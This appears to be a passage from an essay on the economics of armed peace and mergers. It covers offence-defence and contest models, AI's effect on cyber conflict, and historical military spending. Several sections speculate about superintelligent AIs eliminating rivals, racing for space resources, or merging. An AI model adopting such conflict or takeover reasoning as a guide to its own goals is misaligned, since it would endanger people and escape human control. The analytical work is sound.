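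One of the two causes of the recovery is that extra arms become less useful when victory depends mostly on who strikes first. With the formula mx/(mx + a) and equal forces, the value of a little extra force is proportional to m/(m + 1)². This equals 0.25 when neither attack nor defence has an advantage, 0.19 when either has a three-to-one advantage, and 0.08 at ten to one. States therefore put the largest share of their resources into a war when attack and defence are evenly balanced.

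For example, Napoleon attacked quickly in Central Europe with the forces at hand, because the region had good roads and enough food for an army to live off the land. An army of 210,000 occupied Vienna just over two months after the start of the 1805 campaign, and 160,000 men took Berlin nineteen days after invading Prussia in 1806. Russia was poorer and much larger. Napoleon spent half of 1812 assembling 685,000 men to invade it, and lost most of them.

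The other cause is that wars become shorter. Bressler and colleagues model war as a series of operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in stalemate. They set the probability of stalemate at 1/(m + 1), where m is the ratio of attack's advantage to defence's, so the expected number of operations is (m + 1)/m. A war lasts about eleven operations when defence has a ten-to-one advantage, two when the sides are balanced, and 1.1 when attack has a ten-to-one advantage.

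For very patient states, only the shorter wars produce the recovery. Winning is worth so much to them in the long run that they put everything into a war, whatever the balance. This matters for artificial agents, which might care about the very distant future.

Shorter wars also raise the burden of armed peace, because they make conquest less costly. Suppose the rival's territory is worth 0.5 and each operation costs 0.03. As m rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3, the lowest safe burden rises from 1.9% to 9.0% and 24.3%. If wars stayed as long and costly as they were at m = 0.1, the burden would reach only 8.3% at m = 0.3. A technology that helps attackers can therefore raise the burden in two ways, by improving their odds and by reducing the cost of winning.

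The middle of the range is worst because it combines heavy arming in peacetime with long, destructive wars. Japan was in this middle range for more than a century. Castles were hard to capture, and warlords relied on small bands of fighters who served for promised rewards, so no one could conquer and hold much territory. In the late sixteenth century, large professional armies and siege cannon made conquest possible, and by 1600 a single ruler controlled the country. Bressler and colleagues present this as a case in which stronger means of attack eventually left people better off.

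The comparison depends on adding the two states' payoffs together, which gives no special weight to the elimination of one of them. An agent that cares about its own goals would be unlikely to ignore that. The model also assumes that the winner never has to arm again. Toyotomi Hideyoshi had subdued Japan by 1590 and was left with an army of about 250,000 and no enemies at home. Many of the warlords had submitted in return for promises of new conquests. In 1592 Hideyoshi invaded Korea, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Similarly, a merged agent would save nothing until it dismantled its forces or found another use for them.

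Bressler and colleagues prefer voluntary federation to conquest because it avoids the fighting. They compare conquest to the costly price wars John D. Rockefeller fought in the 1870s to drive out competitors, when a merger could have ended the competition without those losses. If federation is impossible, they argue, conquest may still be better than a costly and risky peace. They say that preserving the Union would have justified the American Civil War even apart from slavery.

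Their results also suggest which agents should merge. Unification helps most in an area whose parts can easily attack one another but which outsiders cannot easily attack. Their examples include the islands of Great Britain and Honshu. Two agents on the same poorly defended network would fit if few others could reach them. Two agents already well protected from each other would save much less by merging.

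### When both sides invest more

In the models so far, the offence–defence balance is a fixed number, whatever the size of the forces. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this. An article in War on the Rocks explains that if two armies double in size before an invasion, the increases may not cancel out. A small defending army leaves gaps in a border that extra attackers can get through, but a large enough one leaves none.

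Their model of software shows the same effect. Suppose a defender's system has ten vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an intruder could exploit. Each unit of effort finds one of them, and the two sides search independently. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not also found it, in which case it is called a zero day. An attacker with effort A, facing a defender with effort D, can expect to end up with

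A × (10 − D)/10

zero days, as long as neither effort exceeds 10.

| Defender's effort | Zero days for an attacker making the same effort | Attacker's effort needed to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more effort by both sides mostly helps the attacker. Past the halfway point, the defender has found most of the flaws the attacker finds. At ten units of effort, the defender has fixed every flaw, and extra effort by the attacker achieves nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe count better search tools as an increase in effort, so AI that improves both sides' tools would help attackers at first and defenders later. If the tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits sooner.

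In this model, growth reduces the burden if an agent's resources grow faster than its number of flaws. Complete protection takes ten units, which is 10% of the resources of an agent with 100 units and 1% for an agent with 1,000, provided both have the same number of flaws. If the larger agent also runs ten times as much software, with 100 flaws in it, protection again takes 10% of its resources. The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive defensive advantage only if defenders can find flaws faster than developers introduce them.

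Ground invasions follow the same pattern in their model. Suppose there are ten places to attack and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at one of them to break through. If the two armies are equal, neither can break through once each has half the troops that would usefully fit along the whole border. The pattern appears wherever a defender can eventually cover every point of attack and full cover is enough to stop an attack.

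Missile defence probably does not meet this condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if there were too many. Suppose each has a 90% chance of stopping its target, and a ship's crew will accept an average of no more than one hit per attack. The ship needs 10 interceptors against 10 missiles, 200 against 100 and 3,000 against 1,000. A hundredfold increase in missiles requires 300 times as many interceptors, so equal growth on both sides raises the burden.

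Garfinkel and Dafoe were unsure about drone swarms. Defending drones can hover and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around a target, but no one had shown that this would work. More recently, Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence by wearing down an invading force and making it harder to supply. The advantage depends on buying the drones cheaply, keeping production going under pressure and adapting military doctrine to them.

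Recent work on AI and computer security partly supports the pattern in which attackers benefit first and defenders later. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts the same sequence. It cites the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which the agents took 17,600 actions in four days and were quickly detected as a result. An attacker that uses AI to move faster may also be easier to detect, so greater speed need not mean a longer head start.

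*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), by contrast, models an attacker's AI that both strengthens attacks and erodes existing defences. At first there is nothing to erode, but each added unit of defence gives the AI more to erode, so a defender's initial advantage can shrink as it invests. The model compares the effect of one more unit of investment on each side. This comparison does not determine where the competition will settle, which also depends on costs and on how each side responds.

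Defenders also have to make the investment. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that leading technology companies will probably do so, but that any attacker has an advantage over an organisation that spends nothing on defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that an overall verdict is probably not useful, because the goal is to shift the balance towards defence whichever side it favours now. The term "offense-defense balance" also has several meanings, including the likelihood of attack and the damage it does. Estimates of what attackers spend vary widely, which makes it hard to infer from high defensive spending that attackers have the advantage, as some people have done.

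### What follows for very advanced AI

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models concern the earlier question of whether there will be a second superintelligent AI to share an armed peace with. Only one AI remains if the first AI's attack time is shorter than the second's defence time plus the lag between them. In one of their examples, someone expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, which implies at least a 92% chance of a single AI. In another, the average lag is 15, attack takes 30 and defence takes 3. If these are days, there is only about a 0.3% chance that one AI will eliminate the other.

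Faster AIs could reverse the second result. Suppose greater capability cuts attack time to 3 days and defence time to a few hours, while the lag remains 15 days. The leading AI can now attack 12 days before the other can start its defence. Two AIs that would almost certainly have coexisted become one, unless the lag shrinks too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect that more AI projects would shorten the lag.

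Where several AIs survive, the models suggest that they will have devoted a lot of resources to defence. An undefended AI that is attacked loses permanently, so even a small chance that a defence will work usually justifies building one. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead of its rival has even more reason to defend and less reason to attack. These conclusions follow from the models' assumptions, but those assumptions rule out merging. The AIs cannot bargain, because the leader would still gain by attacking after the weaker one had made concessions. They also meet only once, so the models do not give a yearly cost of armed peace.

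A more speculative argument holds that defenders would have to race for resources in space. Suppose an agent could gain a decisive advantage by building a weapon, such as a laser wide enough to cover the Earth, from unclaimed resources. To defend against this reliably, a defender would have to claim enough of those resources to defeat whatever an attacker could build from the rest. An AI that served a police force or a government might have no mandate to settle space, but it could not protect anyone without doing so. The same reasoning applies to weapons that no one has invented yet, since a defender would have to do the research before an attacker did.

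If this is right, covering every weak point on Earth would not reduce the burden for long, because the resources available for a breakout would keep growing. But the attacker may not have the advantage. A projectile from Earth that took few resources to make might wreck a huge, thin structure in space. Over longer distances, defenders would have plenty of warning. 80,000 Hours' *war in space* considers a projectile fired from 2.5 million light years away at 90% of the speed of light. A defender who saw the launch would have up to 250,000 years to respond, and would only need to nudge the projectile off course. Resources claimed for defence can also serve other purposes, so the burden includes only what an agent ties up in weapons and what it loses by expanding sooner than it otherwise would.

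People also disagree about whether rivalry would last. On one view, arms races will recur with each new technology, since better ways to monitor come with better ways to hide. Ballistic missiles in the 1970s were easier to monitor than cyberweapons are today, and intentions are easy to keep secret. The opposing view is that the world cannot go through a cold war every century with increasingly powerful technology, so it will have to get better at coordination. Automated inspections and treaty enforcement could help.

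The models do not imply that more powerful weapons must take up a growing share of resources, but the risk of disaster does accumulate. If each of ten successive rivalries had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them would be about 35%. This risk is a reason to end the rivalry even if armed peace takes few resources. However, avoiding catastrophe is a separate benefit from saving on arms, and the risk shows only that better coordination is needed, which need not mean a merger.

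The burden during rapid technological change may also be a poor guide to the burden afterwards. *outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* conjectures that nations' relative power cannot keep shifting dramatically for long, because a group with a decisive advantage would use it to entrench itself. The transition would end with one power, several powers or a catastrophe. If several powers remained and their technology stopped improving, none could rely on staying ahead of the others. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the offence–defence balance may be particularly decisive once technology reaches such a ceiling. The cost of a very long armed peace would then depend on whether the most advanced technology favoured attack or defence, and the models take that balance as given.

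## Models of rivalry among many agents

In the two-agent model, rivals arm partly to win a larger share of what they dispute, even if they never fight. Economists study this use of arms in models called contests, where any number of agents can compete for a prize, such as a territory or a market. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, gives military combat, lawsuits, strikes, election campaigns and rivalry between siblings as examples.

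### What rivals spend

The usual contest formula extends Tullock's to n agents. If agent i spends xᵢ on arms, its share of the prize is

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ).

The exponent r, the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a lead in arms turns into a lead in shares. An agent with twice its rival's arms gets twice its rival's share if r is 1, and four times if r is 2.

Suppose n identical agents compete for a prize R. An agent that spends x while each of the others spends y ends up with

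R × xʳ / (xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ) − x.

It keeps buying arms until one more unit brings in exactly one unit of the prize. When all of them spend the same amount, an extra unit brings in r(n − 1)R/(n²x). Each agent therefore spends r(n − 1)R/n², and together they spend

r(n − 1)R/n.

Each still receives R/n, the same as if nobody had armed. (If r is greater than n/(n − 1), this spending would exceed what the agents receive, and some would do better to drop out.)

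The table gives the results for r = 1 as percentages of the prize. The last two columns concern two of the agents, who can stay separate or merge and then compete as one ordinary contestant.

| Agents | Total spent on arms | Net gain of each agent | Two agents' joint net gain if separate | Their joint net gain if merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 25% |
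| 4 | 75% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 80% | 4% | 8% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 2% | 1.2% |

Most of the saving comes from the last merger. Going from ten agents to five saves 10% of the prize, going from five to two saves 30%, and going from two to one saves the remaining 50%. If merging stopped at two blocs, as Dai thought it might, half of the prize would still be spent on arms.

These figures are shares of the prize. As in the two-agent model, the burden of arming also depends on the size of the prize relative to the agents' resources. *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2019) models agents who can seize only part of what the others produce. If that part is a tenth and war destroys nothing, two equal agents who expect to fight over it each put 5% of their resources into arms. If everything can be seized, they each put in half.

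A peaceful settlement doesn't necessarily reduce spending on arms. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2007), a survey of these models, considers two equal agents who dispute all their output. With r = 1, each spends half of its resources on arms if they fight, and also if they settle by dividing the output according to their chances of winning. But if war would destroy half of the output, and the agents agree to split equally what they save by avoiding it, the division depends only partly on arms, and each agent spends a third of its resources on them. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that norms against using threats in bargaining could similarly reduce arms without changing who gets what. Agents could achieve that part of the saving without merging.

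### When a partial merger hurts those who merge

With r = 1, each agent nets R/n². Two agents that merge and compete as one ordinary contestant therefore net R/(n − 1)² together, instead of 2R/n². They gain if

n² > 2(n − 1)²,

which is true when n is 2 or 3 and false when n is 4 or more.

When two of four agents merge, the pair cuts its combined spending from 37.5% of the prize to 22.2%. But its share of the prize falls from a half to a third, partly because each outsider raises its spending from 18.8% to 22.2%. Each outsider's net gain rises from 6.3% to 11.1%, so the outsiders benefit from a merger that leaves the pair worse off. A partial merger benefits its members only if most agents join. The minimum is three out of four, four out of five or eight out of ten.

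Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*, find that the profit from merging depends on the number of contestants, the decisiveness of the contest and the form it takes after the merger. In the example, raising the decisiveness r to 1.2 makes it profitable for two of the four contestants to merge, because contestants waste more when the contest is more decisive, so removing one saves more. If r is 0.5, two contestants lose by merging even when there are only three.

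The calculation assumes that the merged agent is no stronger a competitor than either of its parts was, even though it has the resources of both. This is reasonable when r = 1, because every agent can buy as much force as it wants at a constant price, so being richer gives it no advantage. Combined capacity matters when r is below 1, because each further unit of spending adds less force than the last. A merged agent that keeps both of its parts' forces can divide its spending between them. If r is 0.5, the two forces together count for about 1.4 times as much as a single force that costs the same. *Merger and Collusion in Contests* (Huck, Konrad and Müller, 2002) studies the equivalent decision for firms, which must choose how many of their products to keep in the competition, and shows that the choice depends on the curvature of the contest formula.

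A merger might also make each unit of spending more effective. Kräkel and Sliwka (2002), in *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, derive a formula that covers this case, along with other contests in which costs differ. The next table compares the possibilities when two of four agents merge.

| Merged agent | r | Pair's joint net gain, before → after | Each outsider's net gain, before → after |
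|---|---|---|---|
| Competes as one ordinary contestant | 1 | 12.5% → 11.1% | 6.3% → 11.1% |
| Gets twice as much force per unit spent | 1 | 12.5% → 36% | 6.3% → 4% |
| Competes as one ordinary contestant | 0.5 | 31.3% → 22.2% | 15.6% → 22.2% |
| Keeps both parts' forces | 0.5 | 31.3% → 31.5% | 15.6% → 18% |

If the merged agent keeps the pair's combined capacity, the loss from merging nearly disappears, but the pair gains almost nothing. With five or ten agents, the pair ends up very slightly worse off. Two agents among many would have a strong reason to merge only if merging made them more efficient at producing force. Outsiders would then lose, and might try to stop the merger or respond with one of their own.

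### Free-riding on an ally's defence

Agents can also form alliances without merging. *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts* (Bloch, 2010) traces the economic study of alliances to a 1966 article by Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser. Defence against a common enemy protects every ally, whoever pays for it, so each has a reason to free-ride on what the others buy. The alliance ends up with too little defence, and its large members pay a disproportionate share of the cost.

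For example, suppose two allies have 30 and 10 units at stake, and each values an extra unit of defence at its stake divided by the number of units the alliance already has. The large ally buys 30 units, at which point another is worth what it costs. The small ally buys none, because another unit is worth only a third of its cost to it. A merged agent with 40 units at stake would buy 40 units of defence. Merging would make the two better off overall but increase their spending against outsiders, so a fall in military budgets is not a reliable measure of the gains from merging.

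When alliances compete with each other, free-riding within them can leave every member better off. Suppose four agents form two pairs, with r = 1, and the members of each pair will share any winnings equally. Each member pays the full cost of its own arms but receives only half of what its pair wins, so the four together spend only 25% of the prize, and each nets 18.8% of it. If each pair merged, its single decision-maker would count the whole benefit. Total spending would double to 50% of the prize, and the net gain per original agent would fall to 12.5%.

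Each pair would still choose to merge. Merging raises each member's gain from 18.8% to 22.2% if the other pair remains an alliance, and from 11.1% to 12.5% if the other pair has merged. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since both pairs merge and both end up worse off than if neither had merged. Bloch describes a similar result for how groups share their winnings. Two groups of equal size will each reward members for their effort, although both groups would be better off if both shared equally among their members.

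These figures assume that the allies keep their promise to share the prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas examine what happens if the members of the winning group have to compete again over it. The two pairs then spend a total of 62.5% of the prize's value. An alliance of all four spends 75%, the same as four separate agents, because the whole contest now takes place inside the alliance. A merger avoids this internal contest only if the merged agent pursues the agreed compromise.

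### Which coalitions form

An alliance of two agents against a third is surprisingly hard to explain, because the allies have to divide what they win and each is tempted to leave the effort to the other. Bloch notes that this puzzle is called the "paradox of alliance formation".

Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, finds that when three agents have fixed amounts of arms, two will ally if and only if pooled arms have increasing returns. For example, three agents with equal arms each have a one-third chance of the prize without an alliance. If two of them ally and win, they must then compete with each other on equal terms. When each side's chance of winning is proportional to its arms (r = 1), the alliance wins two times out of three, so each ally still has a one-third chance of the prize. When it is proportional to the square of its arms (r = 2),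 the alliance wins four times out of five, and each ally's chance rises to 40%. When alliances form, the weaker agents tend to join against the strongest.

Konishi and Pan (2021), in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, find that meaningful alliances form only when the allies' efforts are moderately complementary, so that each makes the other more useful. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, model three agents who share power in an authoritarian state and show that two may combine against the third even though they foresee turning on each other afterwards.

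Only a coalition of everyone has no outsiders to arm against. Bloch reports that such a coalition often forms in these models if its members can share the prize peacefully, so economists have to explain why universal peace doesn't always prevail. One possible reason is that agents hold out for better terms. Suppose there are ten agents and r = 1. When all ten compete separately, each nets 1% of the prize. If nine merge, the tenth becomes one of two contestants and nets 25%. An equal share in a complete merger would give it only 10%, so it would demand a much better offer. Each agent would therefore prefer to be the last to join.

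The holdout is in a strong position only if the other agents stay merged without it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss a form of stability in which agents consider all the departures that might follow their own. If the other nine would separate again, the tenth agent would get only 1% by staying out, and an equal share in the merger would be attractive. An irreversible merger would therefore strengthen the holdout's position. The agents could avoid this by agreeing to merge only if everyone joins.

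### Defences that cannot attack

In the contests described so far, each side uses the same arms for attack and defence. Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim separated the two in a 1995 model. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that the model uses an uneven version of the contest formula, which can give the defender an advantage when both sides spend the same amount.

A simple example of this approach uses the offensive advantage m from the deterrence model. Each agent owns property worth 100 units. It can buy defences, which only protect its own property, and weapons, which only seize the property of others. An attacker that spends a on weapons against defences of h takes a share ma/(ma + h) of the defender's property. If h is already in place, the first unit spent on weapons seizes property worth 100m/h, so weapons are not worth buying once h reaches 100m.

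With m = 0.1, spending 10 units on defences makes the property completely safe, and nobody buys weapons. Two agents choosing their defences and weapons at the same time would each spend about 8.3 units on defences and the same on weapons, a burden of 16.5%. Each would seize one-eleventh of the other's property, so neither would gain. With m = 1, the burden would be 50%. Strong defences therefore lower total spending, especially if potential attackers can see them before arming.

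In this example, the number of rivals makes no difference. Defences of 10 units make the first weapon unprofitable for one rival or for nine, so the burden is 10% with ten agents, the same as with two. If two of the ten merge, they save nothing, because the merged agent has 200 units of property to protect and needs defences of 20. They would save something if one wall could protect both halves. Otherwise, the burden stays at 10% until all ten agents have merged.

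### When agents disarm, and when anarchy breaks down

Total disarmament can't last under the Tullock formula, because an agent with even the smallest weapon would take the whole prize from unarmed rivals. Hirshleifer shows that this changes if shares depend on the difference between the agents' arms rather than their ratio. An extra unit of arms then brings in kRp(1 − p), where R is the prize, p is the agent's current share, and k measures how much a lead in arms matters. This is at most kR/4. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and the prize is 100, so an extra unit never brings in more than it costs. Two agents can both disarm and keep 50 each, and the same reasoning applies to ten agents.

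The estimate that ten rivals waste 90% of a prize therefore depends on the ratio formula. Hirshleifer expects ratios to matter on an open battlefield with full information. Differences are more likely to matter where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor or the victor tires. One agent may also give way to another that cares more about the prize. If the prize is worth 400 to one agent and 100 to the other, with k still at 0.04, the first agent spends about 66 and the second spends nothing but keeps a 7% share.

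Models in which agents divide their resources between arms and production have a similar exception. Adam and Sekeris (2010), in *Self-Containment*, trace these models to Hirshleifer and to a 1992 article by Stergios Skaperdas. Both concluded that war was inevitable under mild assumptions, and the best explanation for peace was that fighting technology was too ineffective to make attacking even an unarmed neighbour worthwhile. Later models added other reasons for peace, such as the destruction that war causes. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, find that two countries may also be able to stay unarmed if war would end their trade and both gain enough from it.

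In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer finds that armed rivals can continue to coexist under anarchy only if decisiveness (r) is low enough and every agent's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Suppose two agents spend the same fixed fraction of their resources on arms in every round, and a contest then divides all the resources again. One starts with 1.5 times as much as the other. If r is 0.5, that ratio falls to 1.22 after one round and 1.11 after two. If r is 1.5, it rises to 1.84 after one round and passes 20 after five.

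The income condition limits how many agents can coexist. With r = 1, if each agent needs to net 5% of the prize to survive, at most four can coexist. When anarchy breaks down, Hirshleifer expects either formless disorder or a more organised system such as a hierarchy. Agents in a very decisive contest may therefore have to choose between merging while still roughly equal and waiting for one to dominate.

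*The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) finds instead that anarchy among groups whose members free-ride can remain stable even when contests are highly decisive, although free-riding also makes it easier to disturb. A merged agent does not have this free-riding problem, so merging into a few large agents could make the rivalry between them less stable.

### Losses that do not appear in arms budgets

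Rivalry can also make agents less productive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that when agents dispute everything they produce, the less productive one arms more, because it gives up less output by arming. Suppose two agents have 100 units of resources each, r is 1, and one produces two units of output from each unit of resources while the other produces one. The more productive agent spends 44 units on arms and the other spends 62. Together they produce 150 units instead of 300, and the less productive agent gets 59% of them.

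This affects the terms of a merger. If the two merged and split the extra 150 units equally, the less productive agent would end up with 163 of the 300. The more productive one would also gain 75 units from merging, but would get less than half of the output despite producing two-thirds of it.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe work by Francisco Gonzalez in which agents with armed rivals reject a better technology even when it is free. Others could seize part of the extra output, and an agent that adopted the technology would expect its rivals to arm more heavily relative to itself. The burden of arms therefore understates what these agents lose under armed peace, because it leaves out the extra output the rejected technologies would have produced.

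## The historical record of peacetime military spending

### What states spend now

The lowest safe burden in Fearon's model depends on the offensive advantage and the net prize from conquest, and nobody has measured either well. Military budgets give a more direct estimate of what armed peace costs, at least for states.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its militaries in 2025. This was 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009, and came to $352 per person. After inflation, spending was 41% higher than in 2016.

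Some of this money paid for wars. Ukraine spent 40% of its output on its military, helped by $52.2 billion that its partners gave or lent to its state budget. Russia spent 7.5%, and Israel, which fought Iran for twelve days in June and continued operations in Lebanon and Syria, spent 7.8%. But these three countries account for only about a ninth of the world total. The other countries together spent about 2.3% of their output. Most of them were at peace, though a few fought briefly, as India and Pakistan did in May.

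Military spending varies widely among states at peace. Among the forty largest spenders, Mexico spent 0.7% of its output, Switzerland 0.8%, China 1.7%, the United States 3.1%, Poland 4.5% and Algeria 8.8%. The world average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular pair of rivals would save by merging.

Algeria and Morocco are perhaps the closest real equivalent of the two agents in the models. SIPRI attributes both countries' military spending largely to the long-standing tensions between them, especially over Western Sahara. Algeria's military spending is a quarter of all its government spending, and as a share of GDP it is three and a half times the world average.

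India and Pakistan fit the prediction that the smaller of two rivals spends a larger share of its resources. Pakistan spent 2.9% of its output on its military and India 2.3%, although India spent nearly eight times as much money. India also has to deter China, so its rivalry with Pakistan alone must cost it less than 2.3% of its output.

### The great powers since 1870

The best figures on military spending in the decades before the First World War come from the economic historian Jari Eloranta, who studied sixteen countries. Eloranta and Hoffman report each country's average military burden in *Cliometric Approaches to War*. The table compares the figures for seven of the great powers with SIPRI's figures for the same countries in recent years.

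| Country | Average burden, 1870–1913 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Germany | 2.6% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Italy | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Japan | 5.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Russia | 3.9% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| United States | 0.7% | 3.4% | 3.1% |

The early averages include some wars, and Japan's is high partly because it fought China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05. The eighth great power, Austria-Hungary, spent 3.5%. The average for all eight was 3.1%, compared with 2.3% for the eight smaller countries in the study.

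This is the opposite of the pattern between India and Pakistan. The prediction about smaller rivals assumes only two states, each able to deter the other. Belgium could not match Germany however much it spent, and it could expect other great powers to object if Germany invaded. A small agent may likewise have a light burden because it relies on stronger ones, and merging would then save it less.

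Reliance on others also affects large states. *From the great illusion to the Great War* (Eloranta, 2007) finds that restraint by Britain and the United States encouraged other states to spend more. Something similar may be happening now. European military spending rose by 14% in 2025, which SIPRI attributes mainly to the war in Ukraine and to doubts about whether the United States would defend its European allies.

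Between the world wars, burdens could change quickly. Germany's rose from 1.6% in 1933 to 18.9% in 1938, the last full year of peace in Europe. Italy's stayed between about 4% and 5% for most of the 1930s. Japan's reached 22.7% in 1938, but Japan was already at war with China. Technology changed so fast that many French and Russian weapons were obsolete after two or three years, so equipment that might have lasted for decades became a recurring expense, like soldiers' wages.

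Germany spent so little before 1933 because the Treaty of Versailles restricted its armed forces. Eloranta and Hoffman report an estimate by Max Hantke and Mark Spoerer (2010) that, without those restrictions, Germany's extra military spending in the 1920s would have been about as large as the reparations it owed under the treaty. The restrictions saved Germany a great deal of money, but they did not stop it from rearming within five years of Hitler taking power.

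Military spending stayed high for decades during the Cold War. American spending rose above 10% of national output in 1952–54, around the end of the Korean War, and averaged 6.7% from the Second World War to 1991. The Soviet Union spent 60–70% as much as the United States in the 1950s and briefly spent more in the 1970s. Its economy was much smaller, so military spending must have taken a larger share of its output. Our World in Data's *Long-run trends in military spending and personnel* puts military spending at 6% of world output in 1960. The two superpowers fought other countries but never openly fought each other, and much of this money went toward deterring such a war.

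### Counting soldiers

Sums of money are hard to compare across two centuries, so Fearon's 2018 article instead compares the number of soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants that nine major powers kept in peacetime between 1816 and 2007. For most of them, this number rose from the nineteenth century into the twentieth and later fell.

Fearon attributes the rise to railways and the fall to nuclear weapons. Railways allowed a state to bring a much larger army to a border and keep it supplied. This made a breakout more dangerous, so its neighbours needed more soldiers ready in peacetime. Nuclear weapons made war far more destructive, so states needed fewer arms to deter attack.

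Some countries fit this account badly. Russia had about 800,000 soldiers in 1816 and, according to Eloranta and Hoffman, kept an army of that size throughout the nineteenth century. Its population meanwhile more than doubled, so its soldiers per 1,000 people fell by more than half, even as it built railways. The United States built the largest railway network in the world but kept a very small peacetime army until the 1940s, because it had no strong neighbours. Germany and Japan have small forces today even though they have no nuclear weapons of their own, in large part because they were defeated in 1945 and then protected by the United States.

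Military spending followed a somewhat different pattern from troop numbers. The United States had nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War, yet its average military spending burden was nine times what it had been before 1914. Nuclear weapons may have made war between the superpowers irrational without making peace cheap, because each had to protect its weapons from a first strike and also paid for large conventional forces.

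A shrinking army can also cost more. Eloranta and Hoffman cite an estimate that new technology raised the real cost of each soldier by about 5.5% a year after the Second World War. If output per person grows by 2% a year, the cost of a soldier relative to the average income doubles about every twenty years. A state could then halve its soldiers per 1,000 people every twenty years and still spend the same share of its income on them. Fearon's series is therefore better evidence of how many people states kept under arms than of how much of their income they spent on their armies.

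### How much spending depends on rivals

The saving from a merger depends on how much military spending would disappear along with a rival. The end of the Cold War gives a rough estimate. *Military Spending in IMF Fiscal Policy Advice*, by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, reports that military spending as a share of world output fell by nearly half from its 1970–90 peak, a drop economists call the peace dividend. Each percentage point of that share is now worth about $1.15 trillion a year.

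The end of the rivalry caused only part of the fall. *Military Spending in the Post-Pandemic Era* (Clements, Gupta and Khamidova, 2021) suggests that spending also fell because rich countries were under pressure to reduce their deficits after the 2008 financial crisis, and because developing countries wanted to spend more on education, health and infrastructure. Some of the fall has since reversed. *From Peace Dividend to Defense Buildup* (Center for Global Development) describes a decline between 1990 and 2008 and a worldwide surge after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

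More than half of the burden remained after the main rivalry ended. Many states still had local enemies, and others kept forces in case new enemies appeared. Two agents that merge in a world of many agents would be in a similar position, because each would eliminate only one rival.

William Nordhaus, John Oneal and Bruce Russett (2012) measured the effect of danger on spending more systematically in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, which covers 165 countries between 1950 and 2000. They first estimated each country's probability of becoming involved in a fatal military dispute with another state in a given year, using conditions that theories of international relations treat as causes of war or peace, such as the balance of power, distance, trade and democracy. They then examined how military spending varied with this predicted danger,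 controlling for other influences such as national output, civil war, actual fighting and the spending of friends and foes.

Fighting itself raises military spending, so comparing states that are fighting with those that are not reveals little about what states would pay to deter an attack. Using predicted danger avoids this problem. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett found that a rise of one percentage point in the probability of a fatal dispute increases a country's military spending by about 3%.

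For a country that spends 2.5% of its output on its military, a one-point rise in the yearly chance of a fatal dispute therefore costs less than a tenth of a percent of output. A ten-point rise would increase its military spending to about 3.4% of output. If the relationship also held in reverse, and the yearly chance of a fatal dispute fell from 5% to zero, the country would cut its military spending by about 14%, or a third of a percent of output.

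The 3% figure is much smaller than the peace dividend, but the two measure different things. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett counted the spending of a country's foes as a separate influence, so the 3% leaves out some of the effect of an arms race. Removing a rival would remove both the danger and the rival's arms. Two states may also be unlikely to fight because both are heavily armed. The 3% is good evidence that states respond to external threats, but it probably understates what rivals would save by merging.

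### Whether growth made armed peace cheaper

Output per person in Western Europe rose more than tenfold between 1870 and 2008, according to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates. If greater capability greatly changed the share of resources that armed peace takes, the change should be visible over so long a period.

The record shows no strong trend. The seven great powers in the table had an average burden of 3.0% in 1870–1913, 2.3% in 2016 and 2.9% in 2025. Without Russia, the averages are 2.9%, 1.8% and 2.2%. For most of these countries, the burden is therefore somewhat lower than before the First World War, but not negligible. A series starting in 1960 would show a steep fall, because the world's burden was then more than twice what it is now.

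Military spending has grown greatly in absolute terms since 1870. Even if a country halved the share of output it spent on its military, a tenfold rise in output per person would leave it spending five times as much per person. Since 1960, economic growth has roughly offset the fall in this share, and Our World in Data finds no clear downward trend in dollars spent per person. For example, if the share falls from 6% to 2% while output per person triples, spending per person is unchanged.

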